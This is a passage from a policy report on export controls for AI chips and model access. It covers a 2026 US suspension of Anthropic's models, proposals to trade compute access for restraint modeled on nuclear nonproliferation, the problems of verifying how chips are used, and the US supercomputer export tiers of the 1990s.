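Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found them and wrote the same exploit code. If that is right, Chinese attackers already had the capabilities the order withheld, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding. Officials may have had another concern, since Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group could distill the model.

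The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and let the company's foreign employees use it. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing capacity for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce".

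The staged return amounted to a tier system for models, in which selected American organizations got access before the public and foreign partners. Another American developer released its new models the same day and, at the government's request, limited them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Access depended on who the user was, and the government published no criteria for the tiers.

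The legal basis was doubtful. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that an API user never sees the weights or source code, and that BIS had previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay replies that the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

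This dispute affects any plan to sell model access to a rival. If using a model counts as an export, BIS can use licenses to grade access, as it does with chips, and set different terms for a Shanghai hospital and a Shanghai defense contractor. If it does not, the government has to rely on new legislation or on the developers' own rules. In June the government could, in practice, stop access, but it could not separate the users it worried about from the rest.

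### How allies reacted

The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. French President Emmanuel Macron told a G7 meeting that the order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but that the limits were "strictly nationalist" in some ways, the Grenada Chronicle reported. Canada's leader said the episode showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

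*The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any ally. The letter's scope supports this view, since it covered Anthropic's own staff. But whatever the motive, a European company that had built its software around Fable 5 lost the service.

European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Fable 5 or Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data center investments and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacked the large data centers and the electricity that independence would require.

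American commentators worried that customers would turn to China. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the ban made open models more appealing because no country can suddenly withdraw them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that some countries will look to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia and Oracle gave the same warning about Huawei chips in 2025, but it is more plausible for models because a Chinese developer can supply any number of downloads. Customers who switched would still face some risk, since Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models.

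Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure where they can, and keep open-weight models as a reserve. But a guarantee strong enough to reassure a buyer would restrict the supplier's freedom to cut off service. Washington might accept that restriction with an ally, but being able to cut China off is a large part of the reason for selling it access to models instead of chips.

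They compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being an ally, and China, which had more reason to expect a cutoff, built BeiDou.

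## Access in exchange for restraint: Chips for Peace and the nuclear bargain

In 2026, buyers of American chips and models learned that the US government could change their access within days. A supplier could reduce that risk by announcing in advance that a country will keep its access as long as it limits its own AI in ways outsiders can check. Nuclear suppliers have traded on roughly these terms for decades, and several researchers have proposed the same exchange for AI.

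### O'Keefe's three commitments

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, adapted the nuclear bargain most directly. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own frontier AI. Developers would test a model for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to engineer a pathogen, before releasing it. Models without such capabilities would stay outside the agreement.
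- The members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. A recipient could choose among subsidized use of models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for its own engineers, and cash.
- Together they would keep high-risk AI from states outside the club, mainly by controlling exports of chips and perhaps large amounts of cloud capacity.

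Each commitment supports the others. Shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop developers from escaping it by moving outside the club. A state that broke its commitments could be expelled, which would cut it off from the club's chips and models. O'Keefe thought this threat would be serious because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

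The members would write common standards and put them into their own laws. Experts from a central body would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

Under the 2025 Diffusion Rule, BIS sorted countries into tiers by its own judgment, and even a government that gave Washington security assurances stayed in the middle tier. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a club that countries would join by adopting its rules and stay in by following them, so Poland would face the same test as Germany. The United States would have duties too, whereas the Diffusion Rule left American developers free to use the time gained by delaying AI development abroad however they liked.

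O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join. He noted that China had shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe, and that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless China was in it. On that reasoning, the club would have the strongest motive to invite China after denial had failed, when China needed the club's chips least.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues (2025) describe a certification scheme that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

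### Paying for restraint

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide the benefits a supplier could offer into resources for building AI, such as chips and data; use of finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. They suggest making any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement, because a state with a small AI industry may otherwise see little reason to accept rules that could keep that industry small.

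The form of the benefit matters most if the recipient later breaks its promises. O'Keefe warned that a state could leave the club and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Cash is also hard to recover, but a state that has left cannot spend it on the club's chips. Paid use of a model ends when the supplier closes the account, which protects the supplier but gives the recipient the least security.

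The recipient also has to trust the supplier. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could withdraw the benefits after another country had planned around them, leaving that country more dependent than before. Suppliers could also use the benefits to force weaker states into unrelated concessions, and the paper's view is that commitment and accountability mechanisms will probably be necessary. The American order that shut down Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 shows why a promise alone might not be enough.

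They also argue that a promised share of the gains could make racing less attractive, since a state that expects to benefit anyway loses less by coming second. The promise has to be credible, and what is shared matters, because sharing technology can bring a trailing state close enough to the leader that it tries to win.

Their reasoning about rivals is almost the opposite of O'Keefe's. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They acknowledge that this would be politically harder and riskier than sharing with friends. Their best precedent is a modest one, the satellite-tracking data that the United States shares with China to prevent collisions in orbit. That data protects both sides and does little to help China build better satellites,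 whereas a shipment of AI chips would help it build better AI.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear bargain to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". Under his proposal, the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy, and an international body would guard against its use for weapons. That body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957.

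The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned the idea of access in exchange for restraint into binding duties. It allows the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons. Under Article II, the other members promise not to acquire any. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors check their records and measure their nuclear material to confirm that none is missing. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it.

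Supplier countries added their own conditions. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains that the United States can export reactors and reactor fuel only under a framework agreement that meets Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and that the act also sets criteria for ending cooperation. These agreements generally require American consent before the recipient passes anything to a third country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015). In 1978 the United States began refusing nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992.

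The hardest dispute has been over making fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country can use either to supply its reactors or to make a bomb. In 2004, President George W. Bush called on suppliers to stop selling both technologies to countries that lacked them, but the suppliers did not agree (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The Obama administration instead sought commitments from individual countries. The United Arab Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and Taiwan later did the same, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. American officials called such terms the "Gold Standard".

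The Emirates accepted a permanent, checkable limit in return for reactors. When BIS exempted approved Emirati buyers from chip licensing in 2026, it set no comparable limit on what they could build with the chips.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The nuclear bargain would be a poor model for chips if nuclear assistance made weapons programs more likely, and Fuhrmann (2009) concluded in *Spreading Temptation* that it did. He examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, and found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

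Brown and Kaplow later found a similar effect for the IAEA's own technical aid, as Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report. One difficulty with such findings is that a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to sign agreements and send its scientists abroad, in which case the agreements would partly result from the ambition.

Other scholars disputed Fuhrmann's thesis, beginning with Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) in *Correspondence*. Miller (2017) made the most detailed statistical challenge, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He compared countries that were running or building power reactors with countries that were not, year by year from 1954 to 2000. He argued that power programs give a country technical skills but also expose it to foreign intelligence and make it dependent on imported fuel.

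| Measure | With a nuclear energy program | Without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons program, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
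| Years of seeking weapons in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The second row, which appears to support Fuhrmann, rests on very few events. Miller had 780 yearly observations of countries with reactors running or under construction, so the 0.51 percent rate amounts to four new weapons programs. One was Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor had stopped. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, a country with an energy program had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

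Miller also had few weapons programs to study, so his tests could easily miss a moderate effect. His comparison of success rates depends on whether North Korea had an energy program. If it did, half of the weapons programs in countries with energy programs succeeded, compared with 2 of 7 in countries without them.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. They received knowledge without coming to depend on foreign fuel. If dependence restrains a country, scientific training and small research reactors could be riskier forms of help than power reactors.

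Taiwan is the best example of how control over supply can lead to restraint. It started building power reactors in the 1970s, shortly after starting a weapons program, and relied on American enriched uranium. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the weapons work, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up the program in the late 1970s. But it also depended on the United States for its defense, so the threat to its fuel was only part of the pressure.

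India is the standard case on the other side, and one of Fuhrmann's two case studies. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it had not signed the treaty, and the reactor was not under safeguards. India extracted plutonium from the spent fuel and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Miller's measure does not count the reactor because it produced no electricity.

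Punishment was also weak. Miller notes that the United States imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and waived them when other geopolitical goals seemed more important. A chip club would likewise be tempted to waive penalties for a member whose help it wanted in a war.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Taiwan yielded because a power station needs new fuel every year or two. A chip is more like the reactor than the fuel, since it needs only electricity and maintenance. A country that lost access to new chips could run its old ones for years, and the pressure would build slowly as competitors bought faster chips and the country's own models fell behind. Rented compute and API access are much more like fuel, because a supplier can stop them at once.

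Nuclear fuel also comes in a grade that can't be used in a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a weapon usually needs about 90 percent. A supplier can therefore sell reactor fuel knowing that the buyer would have to enrich it further to make a weapon. Chips have no such divide, since the same processor can run a hospital's software or train a model for designing weapons.

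Designers could try to create a chip equivalent of reactor fuel. The nearest would be a chip with physical limits on its connections to other chips, which Sastry and colleagues discuss. A buyer could run models on small groups of these chips but would find it hard to join thousands of them for a large training run. The limits would not prevent harmful uses of a model that somebody else had already trained.

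The IAEA also has a definite quantity to look for. It treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. These amounts change little over time because they depend on physics. No amount of compute has the same status. The Diffusion Rule drew its line for model weights at 10^26 training operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan's source estimated, two years of progress would produce an equally capable model with

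10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

An inspector still looking for the original amount would miss it. A threshold based on tests of what a model can do, as O'Keefe suggests, would stay useful longer, but inspectors would need access to the model itself. AI also improves gradually, so a state could approach any agreed limit without a sudden, public event like a nuclear test.

Chip supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply, which favors Chips for Peace. When Miller wrote, twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and firms from five countries built most reactors. O'Keefe attributes 90 percent of advanced AI chips to TSMC alone. But eleven of the twelve fuel producers and all five reactor suppliers, including China and Russia, belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country that the United States refuses on safeguards grounds should get a similar response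 from China. Chip suppliers have no such understanding, and Chinese producers could sell to any country that a Western club expelled. Those producers had few chips to spare in 2025, so the threat of expulsion would weaken gradually as their output grew.

Chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe himself emphasizes. An unjust expulsion would therefore do much more damage, because a refusal to sell AI chips affects banks, universities and film studios, while a refusal of enriched uranium affects a few reactors and laboratories.

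### What a rival would have to show

Suppose China asked for unlimited access to current Nvidia chips in return for accepting limits. Under terms like O'Keefe's, it would have to show that the chips were where it declared them, that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run, that its developers had tested their models and protected the weights, and that it had no large undeclared data centers. These claims are much harder to prove than the facts on an ordinary export license. A customer's signed certificate would not be enough, because the government itself might be the one breaking the terms.

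*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods for checks of this kind and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least ready.

Checking the location and number of declared chips is the easiest part of verification. Inspectors could visit, count and seal equipment. They could also measure how long signals take to reach it, a method BIS suggested for the middle tier in 2025.

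Telling what the chips are doing is more difficult. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used, but not for what. Software can recognize AI training from the pattern of power and network use, and researchers have reached 95 percent accuracy with ten types of model. That sounds better than it would be in an inspection. If the software were wrong 5 percent of the time on both kinds of work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs, it would flag

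10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.05 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 jobs,

and five out of six of those alarms would be false. The researchers also tested operators who were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise training as other work, which a state under inspection might do.

A meter built into the chip would be more reliable. In one design that Ansari describes, small circuits scattered across the chip each count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the meter would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100. The chip would then need renewals from the supplier, much as a reactor needs fuel, and a cutoff would take effect quickly.

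No working prototype exists, however. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they had started in 2026, the meters would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making many more chips of its own. Ansari thinks the meters don't have to be unbreakable as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterward, as with the IAEA's seals.

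Chinese officials, who had already turned companies away from the H20 over security concerns, might refuse metered chips anyway. To them, an American chip that reported its use and could switch itself off would be much worse. Some designers recommend building the meters with open-source security processors, which Chinese engineers could examine, but the engineers would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design.

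Hidden sites are the most serious problem, and the nuclear record is discouraging. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not formally declare its reactors to the IAEA until 1992. By then it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without foreign governments knowing. Both governments built their secret programs without a nuclear energy program that inspectors and intelligence agencies could watch.

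A very large data center is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, since it needs a large power supply and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Small sites are harder to find. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which a factory could easily conceal. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would draw about 33,000 times as much. Inspectors could therefore probably find a secret attempt to match the leading laboratories, but not every run that might produce a dangerous specialized model.

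The inspections would also have to cover Chinese chips, because meters on imported Nvidia processors would not reveal a training run on Huawei's. The American rule of 1978 addressed the same problem by requiring safeguards on everything a country had, whoever had supplied it. Under a similar rule, China would have to open all its large data centers, including those that serve the military, to foreign inspectors in return for chips it was already learning to make.

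The treaty's division between states with and without nuclear weapons is another obstacle. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up programs that had not yet produced a bomb. China already has advanced AI, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union, which kept its weapons under the treaty and helped keep other states from getting them. China would probably demand equal inspections of American data centers. The treaty never required the United States to accept inspections, although it voluntarily opened some civilian plants to them. American AI companies would also fear that inspections could expose their trade secrets.

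## The supercomputer export tiers of the 1990s

The United States has already tried sorting countries into tiers for access to computing power, though nobody has yet tried exchanging chips for restraint. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) divided the world into four tiers and limited the speed of computers sold to each. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the system stayed in force for years, so there is a record of what buyers, sellers and officials did under it.

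Export controls on computers long predate the 1990s tiers. CoCom, a committee of Western governments founded in 1949, restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Commerce Department raised its licensing threshold from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, rated a computer's peak speed from its design, much as TPP does for chips today.

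### Who stood where

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set these terms:

| Tier | Countries | License needed | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Mexico and Turkey | Never | – |
| 2 | 106, including Poland, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Brazil | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Approval |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, above 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones | Approval for civilian buyers, case by case for the rest |
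| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer | Denial |

The limits applied to each machine, so a civilian university in Tier 3 could buy any number of 7,000-MTOPS computers without a license. The Diffusion Rule would instead have counted together all the chips licensed to a country.

Officials placed countries in tiers by six criteria, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998): weapons programs, membership in export-control agreements, the quality of a country's own controls, its relations with the United States, UN sanctions and its licensing history. South Korea and Taiwan were in Tier 2 but moved to the first tier in the 2025 Diffusion Rule, while Switzerland and Austria moved from Tier 1 to the middle tier. Israel already shared a tier with Yemen, a pairing that Glueck objected to in 2025.

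The new limits removed most of the licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. American companies exported 3,967 machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more between January 1996 and September 1997. Of these, 72 percent went to Tier 1 and less than 6 percent to Tier 3.

The middle tier's limit probably restricted its members very little. Only five of the 885 machines that went to Tier 2 were faster than 13,000 MTOPS. Even in Tier 1, where buyers faced no limit, only 50 of 2,862 were that fast.

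### Sales to weapons institutes

Tier 3 had separate limits for civilian and military buyers, and the 1996 rule left sellers to determine which kind of buyer they were dealing with. That was hard in China because state companies often had ties to the military and the American government sometimes had information that sellers lacked.

The best-known failures were in Russia. In February 1996 IBM asked permission to sell a computer to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory in the town of Sarov, and the Commerce Department refused that October, according to the Arms Control Association (1998). The laboratory got American machines anyway, and in January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the minister for atomic energy, announced at a press conference that Russia had five American computers for simulating nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association reported that one was an IBM rated at 10,000 MTOPS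 and the other four were Silicon Graphics servers with a combined rating of about 4,400.

In October 1997, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Sale to Russia Weapons Lab Is Probed* reported that a Moscow company had secretly supplied a Russian weapons site with 16 IBM computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 illegal exports and paid an $8.5 million fine. Silicon Graphics later also pleaded guilty and paid about $1.2 million in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

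The four Silicon Graphics servers averaged about 1,100 MTOPS each, well under the 2,000 limit, so the speed limit alone would not have blocked their sale. The sale was presumably illegal because of the buyer, since American rules let the government block exports of computers of any speed to a nuclear weapons program.

Russia refused to return the 16 IBM computers, even after Vice President Al Gore raised the matter. After two years of talks, it agreed to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing center, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

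The best-known case involving China ended better for the US government. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a Chinese military weapons research institute in Changsha, but the computer was back in the United States by November.

Congress responded that month in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the seller needed a license. American officials also had to check on every such computer after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months.

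The checks had limited value. An inspector could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could easily hide what it was doing. China reportedly did not agree to visits until June 1998, and in January 2002 an American official put the backlog of inspections at about 700. BIS has the same difficulty finding out what rented AI chips are used for.

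### How the limits rose

The government intended the 1996 rule to last 18 to 24 months. It based the limits partly on a Stanford University study, which had concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too common to control by 1997. The limits stayed the same for three and a half years, until August 1999, after which the government raised them five times in less than three years.

| Date of change | Tier 2 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
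|---|---:|---:|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 |

The Tier 3 limit grew about 27-fold in six years. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers, though users linked to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs still needed licenses.

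Ordinary computers were improving just as fast. GAO rated a personal computer of 1998 at about 408 MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000, and manufacturers expected one rated at 6,100 that fall. Most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000. A Russian student's desktop could therefore have been as powerful as a computer that would have needed an export license in 1996.

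Officials based the new limits mostly on how powerful widely available computers would soon be. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected a common eight-processor computer to reach 26,000 in early 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) criticized this method for ignoring what foreign militaries could do with the computers. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress mentioned only 22.

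The computer industry made the opposite complaint, that the limits were too tight. Its representatives told Congress that foreign companies would take any sale the United States refused. The evidence for this was weak in the 1990s. In GAO's *Export Controls*, a companion report from 1998, American manufacturers reported losing no Tier 3 sales to foreign competitors, partly because Japan and Germany had similar controls.

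### Why clusters defeated the measure

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on parts of the same problem and exchange results over a network. The export limits applied to individual machines, so a buyer could legally acquire a hundred slow computers and connect them into a cluster after delivery.

By May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers knew of clusters, built from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. When GAO reported this in December 2000, the limit for a single computer going to Tier 3 was still 28,000 MTOPS. About 170 personal computers from 1998, at 408 MTOPS each, would add up to 70,000 on paper. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to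 "a false sense of security."

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Clusters are also slow on problems whose parts depend heavily on one another, since each computer spends much of its time waiting for the others. Still, a country that could not buy a supercomputer could do a great deal with a cluster.

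MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of individual machines. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate, the speed at which it steps through its work, and left out how fast data reached the processor. TPP similarly leaves out memory. MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap home-computer processors had begun to do very quickly for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these operations could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

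BIS replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with a measure that the United States and 39 other countries had agreed the previous December. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

adjusted peak performance = peak speed × weight.

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of custom-built supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. BIS set the new limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at

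0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second,

whereas a machine built from common processors reached it at 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion. BIS had in effect given up on controlling the common processors and concentrated on machines that few companies could make.

That formula would be a poor guide to AI chips, because neural networks mostly use the low-precision numbers it leaves out. A measure of computing power reflects the use that worries officials, so it can become outdated when that use changes as well as when chips get faster.

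### India, China and home-made supercomputers

People who think that denying exports leads countries to develop substitutes often cite India. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer for scientific research but allowed the sale of a smaller one for weather forecasting. In 1988 India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which finished its first PARAM supercomputer in 1991.

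The refusal probably helped the center get its money, but India had other motives. It had sought technological self-reliance since independence, and in 1986 its National Aerospace Laboratories had started on their own parallel computer for studying air flow. The offer of a smaller Cray did not persuade India to drop its own program, which is also a reason for caution about limited access.

India's PARAM supercomputer was a substitute for an American computer, but it used American microprocessors. US Energy Department officials believed in 1998 that it rated about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test it. By then, a civilian buyer in India could import an American machine more than three times as fast without a license. Indian customers bought 19 American computers between January 1996 and September 1997, while India was also building its own.

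China did the same on a larger scale. Its military's National University of Defense Technology had completed the first Galaxy supercomputer in 1983, under the CoCom controls. GAO reported in 1998 that the Galaxy and a second series, Dawning, used American technology and probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS. China claimed 13,000 for the newest Galaxy, which American officials could not confirm. Chinese buyers imported 77 American computers in the same 21 months, with an average rating of

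239,037 ÷ 77 ≈ 3,100 MTOPS,

faster than the confirmed domestic machines. The purchases did not end the Chinese program.

Military demand is the most likely reason. An Energy Department study found that fast computers could help China's nuclear program more than India's, Pakistan's or Russia's, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A weapons laboratory also has reason to prefer a domestic machine that Americans can't inspect, even if it could freely buy a faster foreign one.

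Russia, the counterexample, had faced Western controls for longer than India and had spent three decades trying to build commercially viable supercomputers. But GAO found that its efforts had suffered from economic problems and a lack of customers, and one American official said that Russia had never built a computer better than 2,000 MTOPS. Denial gave all three countries a reason to build their own machines, but how far each got depended more on money, customers and the supply of foreign processors.

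When BIS chose its 2006 limit, it cited Chinese clusters that were built from common processors and already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The United States was willing to sell the parts they used. The present controls are harder to get around by clustering, because they cover the processors themselves and the equipment for making them.

### What carries over to chip caps

A fixed limit ages even if nobody evades it. The limit on renting to Chinese companies without a license, for example, now equals about 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, as Harithas assumed, chips eight times as fast will be on sale after about six years. The limit would then equal

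334 ÷ 8 ≈ 42 chips,

less than one of Nvidia's present 72-chip racks. BIS would have to license many small, routine contracts or raise the number. In the 1990s officials raised the number, and the six-month wait imposed by Congress meant that a new notification level could be out of date by the time it took effect.

Clustering is less of a problem for the newer rules, which count totals instead of rating each machine alone. The remaining gap is that China can buy weaker chips without a cap. The 3 million graphics cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2026 are the nearest modern equivalent of the personal computers in a cluster. They would be slower at training than the best chips, since each has less memory and a slower connection to the others, but large numbers can partly make up for that.

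Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the computer tiers had a record of promoting countries. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) moved Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The Baltic states rose from Tier 3 to Tier 1 between 1996 and 2002, and Bulgaria followed in 2006. BIS credited Bulgaria's stronger export controls and its membership in NATO and four export-control groups. Governments presumably also pressed their cases in private, but Bulgaria's promotion after ten years suggests that Washington rewarded changes a country could make. Congress slowed the process by requiring 120 days' notice before a country could leave Tier 3.

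In January 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration merged the middle tier into Tier 1 on the grounds that its members posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States (*Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). India and Israel stayed in Tier 3 with China and Russia. President Clinton said that month that he would have preferred to end the computer controls altogether, but the 1997 act required him to keep them. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions.

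## Does limited access weaken the incentive to race?

Under the tiered US export controls on computers in the 1990s, India and China imported American machines and kept building their own. Limited access did not end either country's computer program, but neither country could count on buying the fastest machines, so a larger or more reliable supply might have had more effect.

Whether limited access weakens the incentive to race also depends on what the buyer wants. Most middle-tier countries want enough compute for their own companies and public services. A rival wants to keep up with the supplier, so an offer that satisfies a middle-tier country may leave a rival with as much reason to race as before.

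### The cases compared

One useful case from outside AI is the rule known as the China Rule, which BIS issued in 2007. It required American companies to get a license for certain products if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how Chinese companies responded. The table compares the China Rule with the other main cases. It lists middle-tier and friendly countries first, then rivals and India, which shared a tier with China in the 1990s.

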